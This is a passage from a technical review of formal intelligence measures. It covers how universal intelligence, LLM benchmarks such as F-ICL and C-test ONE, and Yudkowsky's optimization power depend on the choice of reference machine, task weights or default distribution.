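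AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but this result does not cover actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the machine is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. In a choice between slot machines, AIXI can likewise get stuck on any one whose expected payout is above zero.

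Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to every state are an exception, because no mistake in them is permanent. Whatever the prior over this class, the optimal agent approaches the best possible performance if it plans further and further ahead. The dependence on the machine therefore comes partly from including environments with irreversible consequences, but a measure that left them out would not capture an agent's ability to avoid disasters.

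### Short interpreters exclude too little

The obvious defence is again to require that the reference machine and an ordinary machine each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of the interpreters their machines need. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that implements the ordinary machine U on U itself, and c is a constant.

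| Machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent for m steps | K(U) + K(m) + c | m |
| Dogmatic about π, with threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + c | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifferent machine needs a million extra bits to run U, so the requirement excludes it. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001 needs only 10. The number of extra bits U needs to run the dogmatic machine depends mainly on how complicated π is. Enforcing a long list of arbitrary moves takes a long interpreter, but enforcing "do nothing" takes a short one. A limit on interpreter length therefore excludes complicated dogmas but not simple ones.

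Leike and Hutter also note the same circularity that arises in the search for natural machines. They consider both of their constructions unnatural and hope the results can guide the search for something better. Their theorems show that bad machines exist, which is compatible with Legg and Hutter's observation that natural choices of machine hardly affected the order of simple agents.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that if a class of universal machines is good for induction, it cannot allow arbitrary weights, so a definition of "natural" has to block the mixing step somewhere.

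*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That may be a good objection to the particular weights 2^(−K), but the lemma would still hold without a preference for simplicity, because it needs only positive weights that a computer can approximate from below, whatever the reason for choosing them.

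### Optimality without weights

Another way to avoid dependence on the choice of machine is to compare agents without combining their results across environments, which requires no weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter proved that every agent π is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in some. If a rival does better than π in some environment, the two must act differently after some shared history. We can then build an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does, and 0 forever if it does anything else. π beats the rival in this environment, so the rival does not do at least as well everywhere. The environment needs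 only finitely many states, so the result still holds when the class is restricted to fairly simple environments.

Together with the mixing lemma, this implies that if two agents' expected rewards differ in any environment, each beats the other in some environment, so a suitable choice of weights can rank either one first. This holds for the random agent and the table-keeping learner. *Realism about the external world* (2026), which builds a theory on Solomonoff's probabilities, counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By that standard, universal intelligence would never rank one agent above another.

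Weak asymptotic optimality is a better criterion. It requires that, in every computable environment, the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero over time. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added deliberate exploration, achieves this on any reference machine, but AIXI doesn't.

The criterion has two serious flaws, however. First, it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that walks into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0.01 forever has a gap of zero from then on. Second, an agent must explore a great deal to meet the criterion in every environment, so BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The criterion is independent of the machine because it ignores everything that happens in any finite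 period, which is a serious drawback in a measure of intelligence.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to both the reference machine and the dominance of simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. In his alternative, each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. He defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

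Alexander counts infinitely many votes with an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of voters win. The empty set never wins, any set that contains a winning set also wins, and the overlap of two winning sets wins. For every set of voters, either the set or its complement wins. These rules prevent cycles. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on their overlap, which also wins. An ultrafilter is free if no single voter decides every election.

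This lets Alexander prove results that he doubts anyone will prove for Legg and Hutter's score. One result concerns "teams", agents that act like their first member if the first observation is even and like their second member if it is odd. If both members of one team are more intelligent than their counterparts in another, the first team is more intelligent. But the proof also shows how extreme the rule is, because either the environments that start with an even number or those that start with an odd number form a winning set, and the other group has no influence.

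Rankings here depend on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of reference machine. If A beats B in all but finitely many of the listed environments, every free ultrafilter ranks A higher. But if the list includes all computable environments and the two agents behave differently in at least one, each beats the other infinitely often, because an environment built to favour either agent has infinitely many variants that differ only in irrelevant details. Every infinite set belongs to some free ultrafilter, so one free ultrafilter ranks A higher and another ranks B higher.

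Alexander accepts that different electorates rank agents differently and suggests that they may measure different kinds of intelligence. He thinks a definition should turn unavoidable arbitrary choices into an explicit parameter. This principle is reasonable, but his parameter, a free ultrafilter, is harder to use than a reference machine because logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one.

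### Bennett's interpreter and his replacement

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees Leike and Hutter's results as a consequence of treating intelligence as a property of software alone. He calls the software f₁, the hardware or other interpreter that runs it f₂, and the world in which it succeeds or fails f₃. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone leaves out f₂, which can change the result. Bennett compares this separation of software from its interpreter to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

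Bennett proposes to measure what a system's behaviour rules out instead of how long its description is. The measure starts from a vocabulary, a finite set of distinctions that a body can make. A policy is a set of commitments expressed in that vocabulary, and its weakness is the number of ways to add commitments without contradiction, counting the option of adding none. Bennett recommends choosing the weakest policy that fits the examples seen so far. He proves that this policy is the most likely to fit a wider task if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) cites experiments in which choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 percent.

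The same paper proves that if the vocabulary contains every possible distinction, a single element can express any behaviour, so all behaviours are equally simple. This is a good argument that simplicity depends on the vocabulary, but weakness depends on it too.

*Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" and gives a formula that makes it easy to check that a change of vocabulary can reverse a ranking. Each context in which a system permits *a* outputs contributes a factor of 2^a − 1, the number of non-empty sets of permitted outputs. Suppose two systems fit the data equally well and differ only in two new contexts. The first permits "grey", "blue" and "green" in one context and only "blue" in the other, so its freedom is 7 × 1 = 7. The second permits "blue" and "green" in both, so its freedom is 3 × 3 = 9. If the vocabulary now distinguishes "light grey" from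 "dark grey", and the first system permits both shades, its freedom rises to 15 × 1 = 15. The second system's freedom is still 9, so the first now ranks higher.

The distribution over tasks also matters. A system that permits six outputs in one context and one in each of three others has a freedom of 63, while one that permits two in each of four contexts has a freedom of 81. But if the future task demands a single context-output pair, drawn at random from all such pairs, the first system is more likely to meet the demand, because it permits nine pairs and the second permits eight. Bennett notes that a different distribution of future demands can reverse the order.

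Bennett's experiments show the same thing. He trained sets of generators on data in which some of twelve outputs were much more common than others, then tested them on new contexts where all twelve were equally common. He compared choosing a generator by fit to the training distribution alone with choosing by freedom among those that fit nearly as well as the best. Choosing by freedom did better in 29 of 30 simulated worlds and raised the average success rate from 0.317 to 0.389. On data with the original frequencies, it lowered the rate from 0.787 to 0.765.

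Bennett's best reply is that a vocabulary, unlike a universal machine, belongs to a physical body, so the theorist doesn't get to choose it. This works to the extent that the body determines which distinctions count. But he also says that for images or language, someone must declare the vocabulary before making comparisons. He defends the uniform distribution over tasks by arguing that any other choice would imply that the environment favors some goals. As with the cube factory, though, a distribution that is uniform in one vocabulary is generally uneven in another.

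### General intelligence relative to a task distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One of its requirements, breadth, is that the agent must reach a set standard on all but a small share of the tasks drawn from the distribution.

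The paper's proposition on "distributional identifiability" states that when more than one distribution is allowed, a predicate that doesn't depend on the distribution can't agree with this definition under all of them. Suppose an agent can do written tasks but not practical ones, and the allowed failure rate is 10%. The agent meets the breadth requirement if 95% of the tasks are written but not if 80% are. A predicate that doesn't depend on the distribution gives the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one.

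Majumdar's proof is looser than this example. Majumdar infers that the verdict must differ between distributions because an agent's average performance does, but two different averages can both be above the standard. The proposition therefore also requires that some agent passes under one of the distributions and fails under another. This is easy to arrange when any distribution is allowed, for instance by putting all the probability on a task that the agent can do and then on one that it can't.

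Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can overturn the verdict. His theorem supports a weaker claim, because its construction moves an amount of probability greater than the allowed failure rate onto a task the agent fails. An agent that fails 1% of the tasks when the limit is 5% still meets the breadth requirement after any change that moves up to 4% of the probability.

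## Intelligence tests that fix a concrete reference machine

Leike and Hutter deliberately designed reference machines that can reverse almost any ranking. But someone running an intelligence test has to pick one machine, usually a simple or familiar one, and can then check how much the results change on another.

### From letter series to random programs

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced an early test of this kind, the C-test, in 1998. Its questions are letter series like those in IQ tests, generated by short programs on a tiny machine with three registers. The length of the shortest program found for a series determines its difficulty.

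Each question also needs a single right answer. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be c, if each letter appears once more than the one before, or d, if every letter after a appears twice. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test excludes this series. Because the length of a rule depends on the reference machine, the choice of machine affects which questions are acceptable as well as how hard they are.

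Searching for the shortest program takes a lot of computation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* reports that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test required running over 2 trillion programs. Shane Legg and Joel Veness avoided this search in their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), by generating programs at random and using each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments automatically get more weight, as in universal intelligence. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

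The environments are programs in an extended version of BF, a language with only eight one-character instructions. In each round, the program reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. A random bit determines whether all the rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, one tracked the average reward of each action, three used versions of Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action in each situation), and one, MC-AIXI, approximated AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI at the top. The results were qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape instead of 5, with the reward and observation in reverse order, and with more computation per round. Episode length affected the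 ranking more than these changes to the machine did. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its top place, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

But these are all small changes to one language. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, but say they have some hope because BF was the first and only machine they tried.

### A machine small enough to enumerate

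Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, use an even smaller programming language to test how language models infer a rule from examples in a prompt. Their machine, F, has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, start a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1, and end the loop. Programs are encoded with six symbols, one for each instruction and one for "stop", so a program with L instructions takes (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, or 37 bits for 13 instructions.

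They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, so they can calculate exact predictions. Given some examples, they keep the programs that fit all of them. The probability of an output is the total weight of the kept programs that print it, divided by the total weight of all the kept programs.

F is biased towards zeros because its tape starts out full of them, so they take less code to print. The first bit of an output is 1 with probability only 0.278. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by adding a bit to each program that determines whether to swap all 0s and 1s. The corrected machine treats each problem the same as its version with 0s and 1s swapped. This works well for a bias that corresponds to a simple symmetry, but there is no similar symmetry between F and a machine with different instructions.

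The benchmark, F-ICL, has two scored tasks. In the induction task, a model sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the program's output for a new input. In the continuation task, the model predicts an output one symbol (0, 1 or "end") at a time. The score depends on the distance between the model's probabilities and those calculated from F. A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible prediction scores 0. A "keystroke" baseline, which gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 at every step, scores 1/2.

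Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model configurations, of which 81, covering 46 models, provided the probabilities needed to compute the score. Of the 46 models, 45 were farther from the F reference than the keystroke baseline was. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51. Yet models answered up to 92% of the induction questions correctly, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with closeness to the reference.

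The keystroke baseline is itself a reference machine, since it gives the same probabilities as a machine that can print symbols but has no loops. The result therefore shows that the models' predictions are farther from those of a machine with loops than one particular loopless machine's predictions are. It does not show that the models reason worse than random typing. The prompts also mention only a fixed program, without describing F or its weights, so a model has no particular reason to adopt this prior.

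### How much of the result depends on F

The F reference was worse than the baseline at predicting the symbols that appeared in the continuation task. Its average log-loss, the measure of prediction error that Sterkenburg uses, was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the baseline. Of the 80 configurations with usable data, 39 predicted the symbols better than F did.

The main reason is that the test uses equal quotas for different output lengths and levels of complexity instead of drawing questions in proportion to F's weights, so it includes many outputs to which F assigns low probability. For example, every output in the sample has at least three bits, but F assigns an average probability of 0.82 to ending after two. A model that learned perfectly from F would make the same mistake.

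Ozelim and Zenil therefore repeated the comparison using only the probabilities of 0 and 1, leaving out "end". Of the 80 configurations, 69 were still farther from F than the baseline. But the ranking of the configurations changed greatly, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the old and new orders (1 means identical and −1 means exactly opposite). So the finding that most configurations are farther from F than the baseline is fairly robust to this change, but claims about which model is closest to F are not.

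Calculating the induction reference from programs of up to 6 instructions instead of 13, while also changing how programs were weighted, produced nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.975. This is limited evidence that the ranking is robust to the choice of programs, because the longer programs have very little weight on these questions.

The closest thing to a change of machine is a comparison with published complexity estimates from a different family of Turing machines. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 for strings of up to 12 bits. But nobody has used the second family to calculate the conditional predictions that F-ICL needs, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would score under that family.

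Renaming F's instructions would not be a real test, because all the predictions stay the same if every program has a renamed counterpart of the same length that does the same thing. As Ozelim and Zenil point out, the invariance theorem does not rule out dependence on the choice of machine here, because the constant for translating between two machines could easily be as large as the 37 bits of the longest programs.

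### What the bounds for rival priors rescue

Ozelim and Zenil give two bounds that hold for any reference machine. These address the possible objection that the models are good Bayesian reasoners that use a different machine.

Both work like the error bounds for Solomonoff's predictor. If a Bayesian predictor gives the true rule a prior weight of w, its total log-loss is at most −log₂ w, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024. Likewise, if a rival prior gives F's predictions a weight of 1/1,024, its total loss exceeds F's by at most 10 bits.

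The total loss was above 10 bits in 86.7% of pairs of a configuration and a sequence, and above 20 bits in 39.3%. It exceeded F's loss by more than 10 bits in 29.6% of pairs. If the models are using another prior, that prior must therefore often have assigned the truth a low weight. One can calculate this constraint without knowing anything about the rival machine.

But a loss of 10 bits is not very high on these sequences. They require 6.5 predictions on average, so the F reference, which is certainly Bayesian, loses about 17 bits in total on average, and the keystroke baseline loses about 10. Much of the models' loss also comes from predicting when an output ends. If we count only the loss from predicting the output's bits, the total exceeds 10 bits in just 26.1% of cases and 20 bits in 8.4%.

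The sequences also have at most nine symbols. A Bayesian predictor that gives the true rule a weight of 2^(−100) can make any predictions for the first nine symbols and still converge later, so no result on this test can rule out every alternative prior. Longer sequences would make the bounds more useful, because a loss that kept growing would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

The bounds also don't make the test questions, scores or rankings independent of F. All the sequences come from F's programs, and another machine would supply different ones. Ozelim and Zenil say the scores and rankings are meaningful only relative to their choice of reference.

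### Language models as reference machines

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes the opposite approach and chooses a machine that already contains a great deal of knowledge. In C-test ONE, his successor to the C-test, the reference machine is a language model and the programs are descriptions in ordinary language. One sequence might list the English monarchs, which a short description can specify only if the machine already contains their names.

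The test measures difficulty with a version of Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }.

Here τ(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. The formula gives 20 bits for a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps, but only 16 bits for a 12-bit program that runs for 16 steps. Kt therefore ranks the longer program first, while Kolmogorov complexity would rank the shorter one first. The formula comes from a search that tries all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. The search finds a given program's output within about 2^|p| × τ(p) steps, and Kt is the logarithm of the smallest such number.

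For a language model, Hernández-Orallo replaces program length with the improbability of the description, measured in bits. If the model assigns the tokens (words or parts of words) of a description probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, the description has a length of 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. The length is conditional on the part of the sequence already shown, so a description needs to supply only what the model can't infer from that part. The running time is the number of tokens the model generates before it finishes its answer.

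In one item, the terms cycle through Michelin star ratings, the five basic tastes and the days of the week. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four of the tastes, and must give the next five. Without a hint, the reference machine, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, got this wrong because it went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it answered correctly. The hint contributes 31.6 bits to the difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the model generated add 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits.

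Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generated 151 sequences, of which 107 passed a check that their descriptions reliably produced them. For Qwen3-14B, 71 of these had no rival continuation with a similarly simple description. In 51 cases, the search also found a description that enabled Qwen3-14B to continue the sequence correctly, and these became the certified items.

Twelve language models then took the test. Over the 51 items, the rank correlation between Kt and the models' performance was −0.79, so items with a higher Kt were usually harder. Most of this correlation doesn't depend on the details of Kt. It is −0.78 if the running time is left out, and −0.68 if Kt is replaced by the number of characters in an item's original description.

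### Swapping the language model

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines: Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, and Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model about the same size as Qwen3-14B. The correlation in the table is between difficulty and performance over all twelve examinees.

| Reference machine | Certified items | Correlation | Highest difficulty, in bits |
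|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 |

Changing the reference machine hardly affected the ranking of the examinees. An examinee's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to one half. The rank correlation between abilities measured with different machines was 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, 0.92 for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, much as if the unit of measurement had changed.

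A rank correlation of 0.92 still allows some reversals. The success rates Hernández-Orallo reports imply an ability of about 87 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Qwen3-14B's scale. On Phi-4's scale, Haiku has 78 and Flash-Lite has 98. GPT-5.6 Sol drops from first place on Qwen3-14B's scale to third on Phi-4's, though only by about a bit.

The difficulty of individual items is much less stable across models. One item has a difficulty of 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4, while another has a difficulty of 97 on Qwen3-14B and 12 on Phi-4. The item about tastes has a difficulty of 74.9 on Qwen3-8B but could not be certified on Phi-4.

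To test whether a machine's scale favours that machine, Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 the 28 items that both had certified, then compared how well each machine's Kt values predicted which items each model solved. Qwen3-14B solved 21 and Phi-4 solved 15. Each model's results correlated more strongly with its own Kt values than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4. For the twelve other examinees, the two sets of values predicted results almost equally well, with average correlations of −0.35 and −0.33.

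This is some evidence that a reference machine's scale suits that machine best, but it comes from only two models and mostly easy items. Phi-4's advantage almost disappears without one item, and the two models had different rules for when to stop generating text. A more obvious bias is that a machine certifies only items that it can solve with some description. Hernández-Orallo therefore keeps the reference machines out of the main comparison.

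### Agreement between similar machines

The ranking can be stable even though the difficulties aren't, because all three machines select their items from the same 107 sequences. If one examinee does better than another on nearly all of these, it will usually rank higher whichever items a machine certifies and whatever difficulties it assigns them. Agent C in the two-task example likewise came last under any weighting. The rankings therefore agree partly because the examinees' abilities vary so widely, from below 10 bits to about 160 on Qwen3-14B's scale.

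One would also expect this agreement from machines that learned from much of the same human text. They have learned the same lists and assign high probability to similar phrases, so they give short descriptions to similar patterns. Two of the three models belong to the same family, and those two agree most closely. The three are not a representative sample of universal machines, and it isn't clear what would be, since Müller failed to find a natural distribution over such machines.

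Hernández-Orallo reasonably replies that the test is meant to be relative to human language and culture. On that view, agreement between language models is the right kind of robustness, and a machine that needs a hundred bits to encode the word "Tuesday" is irrelevant. He acknowledges that the present items are in English and mostly reflect Western culture, and suggests changing the models to suit other languages. Tying the test to human language and culture makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but it also gives up on a measure that doesn't depend on any particular culture.

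The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why it would be useful to compare reference machines that differ more. It has the highest ability of the twelve examinees on Qwen3-14B's scale, but its F-ICL score of 0.33 is below the median and below the 0.43 of the original GPT-4o from May 2024. We can't attribute this contrast to the machines alone, because C-test ONE scores answers while F-ICL scores probabilities, and F-ICL ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual reasoning. A cleaner experiment would keep the examinees' answers fixed and calculate the difficulties on a machine with no knowledge of human language. But many of the C-test ONE items might not work on such a machine. The original three-register machine would need a program that spells out every weekday and every taste, and a program that repeats the terms already shown could be simpler than one that states the intended rule.

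## Optimization power and the choice of outcomes and their weights

Universal intelligence combines an agent's results on many tasks, so someone has to weight the tasks. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that applies to a single result and needs no set of tasks. It quantifies how small a target a system has hit.

The measure has two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best but does not specify how much better one is than another. The other is a weighting of the outcomes. For a finite list, Yudkowsky allows simply counting them, which gives each the same weight. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

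OP(x) = −log₂ (weight of the outcomes at least as good as x / weight of all outcomes).

If half of the outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 1 bit. Each halving of that fraction adds 1 bit, so the score is about 20 bits if only one outcome in a million is at least as good.

A system's optimization power depends on which preferences we attribute to it. If someone flips a coin 30 times, we can always imagine a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence, and the result scores 30 bits relative to that mind's preferences. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that attributing preferences to a system shorten the total description of what happens. The imagined mind fails this test because stating its preferred sequence takes about as many bits as stating the result. But description lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine matters again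 whenever we have to infer the preferences.

### Splitting the outcomes

Suppose a gardener ranks eight possible conditions of a garden, and the garden ends up in the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the score is 2 bits. We could split each of the six worse conditions according to which of five weeds is the most common. Or we could instead split each of the two best conditions according to which of five colours the roses are. The gardener doesn't care about either difference.

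| Description | Outcomes at least as good | All outcomes | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions | 2 | 8 | 2 bits |
| Each of the six worse conditions split into five | 2 | 32 | 4 bits |
| Each of the two best conditions split into five | 10 | 16 | 0.68 bits |

The garden and the gardener's preferences are the same in every row. By splitting conditions into more outcomes, we can make the score as high or as close to zero as we like. Splitting each of the worse conditions into 341 parts gives 2,048 outcomes, of which two are good enough, so the score is 10 bits. Splitting the two best conditions instead moves the score toward zero.

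A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several measures of this kind, gives an extreme example of the trick. The list of outcomes contains one in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If the list has 1,023 of these, anyone who prefers the laws to hold scores 10 bits without doing anything.

However, under a single preference ordering, a better sure outcome never scores lower than a worse one, whatever the weights. If outcome y is better than outcome x, every outcome at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, so the target for y lies inside the target for x and can't weigh more. The weights determine only the size of the gap between the two scores, which can be zero.

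The guarantee does not extend to agents with different preferences. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and b happens. One agent ranks them a, b, c from worst to best, and another ranks them c, b, a. If the outcomes have equal weights, both agents score 0.58 bits. If a has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the first agent scores 2.32 bits and the second 0.15. Exchanging the weights of a and c swaps the two agents' scores.

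### Sure outcomes and gambles

Few optimizers can guarantee an outcome, so we also need a score for actions with uncertain results. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses expected optimization power, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities under the action. With a, b and c again ordered from worst to best, we can compare getting b for sure with an even chance of a or c.

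| Weights of a, b and c | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Even chance of a or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 2.32 | 3.32 | 1.66 |

The gamble scores higher than b under equal weights (0.79 bits against 0.58) but lower under the other weights (1.66 bits against 2.32). Refinement alone can cause this reversal. If we set weights by counting outcomes and split a into eight equally bad variants, there are ten outcomes, and the weights of a, b and c become exactly 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

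A preference ordering doesn't determine how to trade b against a gamble. Someone who thinks b is almost as good as c has the same ordering as someone who thinks b is barely better than a, but the first would take b and the second would gamble. Averaging the bits compares b with the gamble using numbers that come from the weights, not from either person's preferences.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that comparing uncertain results requires numerical values for the outcomes. We can use the bits as those values, but then finding the strongest optimizer is ordinary reward maximization, with rewards that depend on a reference distribution. This makes an ordering without numbers much less useful than it first appears. Measures that use the size of utility differences take the values from the preferences rather than from a reference distribution.

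### Weights from a world without the optimizer

The usual fix for the splitting problem, which already appears in Yudkowsky's post, is to weight each outcome by the probability it would have if there were no optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls these probabilities the default distribution and interprets them as our beliefs about what will happen if we don't act, or if we take some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default probability of doing at least this well was 1/4.

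Splitting an outcome into finer ones no longer changes the score, because the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole. If a neglected garden has a 1/4 chance of ending up in one of its two best conditions, the second best scores 2 bits however many weeds and colours we distinguish. Adding outcomes that break the laws of physics has no effect either. The laws would almost certainly hold without an optimizer, so an outcome scores close to zero for obeying them.

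This works only if we know which default to use. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. Suppose there are ten intersections with three ways to go at each, and only one route arrives on time. If the default driver turns at random, the chance of arriving on time is 1 in 59,049, so the friend scores 15.8 bits. If the default driver follows the road signs and chooses correctly nine times in ten, the chance is about 35% and the friend scores 1.5 bits.

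*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats the default as a reference agent, which can be one that does nothing. Putting that agent in the same environment gives a probability for each state, given a distribution over starting states and a time at which to compare the results. According to the post, there is no obviously natural way to make these choices.

People make a similar choice when they judge how impressive something is. Yudkowsky notes that they presume a base level of intelligence, so a solution obvious to a human counts for little even if no chimpanzee could find it. He distinguishes impressiveness from optimization power, treating it as a more complicated quantity that depends on facts about humans.

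### Removing the agent from the baseline

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2023) argues in *Meaning and Agency* that the airport example has a deeper difficulty. The default distribution can't simply be what Yudkowsky believes, because he believes that his friend knows the way. If he is 99% sure that they will arrive on time, arriving on time scores 0.01 bits. To get a useful baseline, he has to forget that the driver is pursuing a goal while keeping the rest of his beliefs about the city, the car and the roads.

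Demski points out that it isn't clear how to construct this baseline in general, though it is easy for a friend in a car. An algorithm would have to draw a boundary around the agent to delete it, so it would probably need an "agency detector". We can then use the measure to test something we already suspect of being an agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

One reader replied that people perform this kind of deletion all the time and get meaningful results. To judge a friend's competence, for example, we imagine a typical person in the same situation. Sometimes no deletion is needed, as when a hiker who expects a forest finds rows of suburban houses and can use her beliefs from a moment earlier as the baseline. Demski agreed about many such cases but doubted that anyone could formalize the deletion satisfactorily without already having a way to detect agents.

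The same reader suggested comparing what happened with every possible trajectory of the whole system, which avoids deleting anything. This requires weighting the trajectories, which the reader accepted, arguing that optimization only means something relative to some expectation.

Demski proposes replacing the baseline with what he calls endorsement. Suppose Alice imagines wanting to reach the airport, and then learns which way Bob turned. If she would make the same turn, whichever way he went, she endorses Bob as pursuing that goal. This test requires only her ordinary beliefs, including her belief that Bob knows the city.

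Endorsement is still relative to Alice. If she is a strong chess player, she would not copy a beginner's moves, even though the beginner is obviously trying to win. Demski suggests handling such cases by judging from beliefs based on less data or computation, but this again requires choosing a baseline.

Endorsement also gives a yes-or-no answer instead of an amount. Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice Alice follows when she knows both choices, but a reader showed that this doesn't always give a consistent order. Suppose Ann guesses a hidden coin correctly 99% of the time and Ben 75% of the time, while Cal reports only whether Ann is wrong. Alice follows Ann over Ben, and Ben over Cal. But if Cal reports that Ann is wrong, Alice does the opposite of what Ann recommends, so she doesn't always follow Ann over Cal.

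### Beliefs or facts about the world

Garrett Baker raised a related objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Baker argued that if the measure depends on a prior, learning how an agent works should make its actions less optimized, so a programmer who knows exactly where an algorithm will end up could no longer regard it as an optimizer.

The reply was that the measure is meant to be relative to a prior. It quantifies how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, which we can calculate even when we are certain there is one. A mechanic who understands a thermostat perfectly can still work out how unlikely a steady 20 degrees would be without it.

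This reply fits Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. But the number of bits is incomplete as evidence. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared it to a p-value, which leaves out how probable the result would be if an optimizer were present. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

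Baker was not satisfied, because he thinks optimization should be a fact about the world. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis that an atom exists predicts what we see. Such a definition describes an observer's inferences, and he doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from it.

Another participant added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that this difference comes from the surroundings and the agent's abilities. A default distribution can represent the difference only if we already know how hard tacos are to get in each place, so on this view finding the right distribution is "the entire problem".

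I think the best answer is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the optimizer. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1/2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits, and becoming more certain about the robot doesn't reduce that score, because the score depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who objects to counterfactuals can instead run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without.

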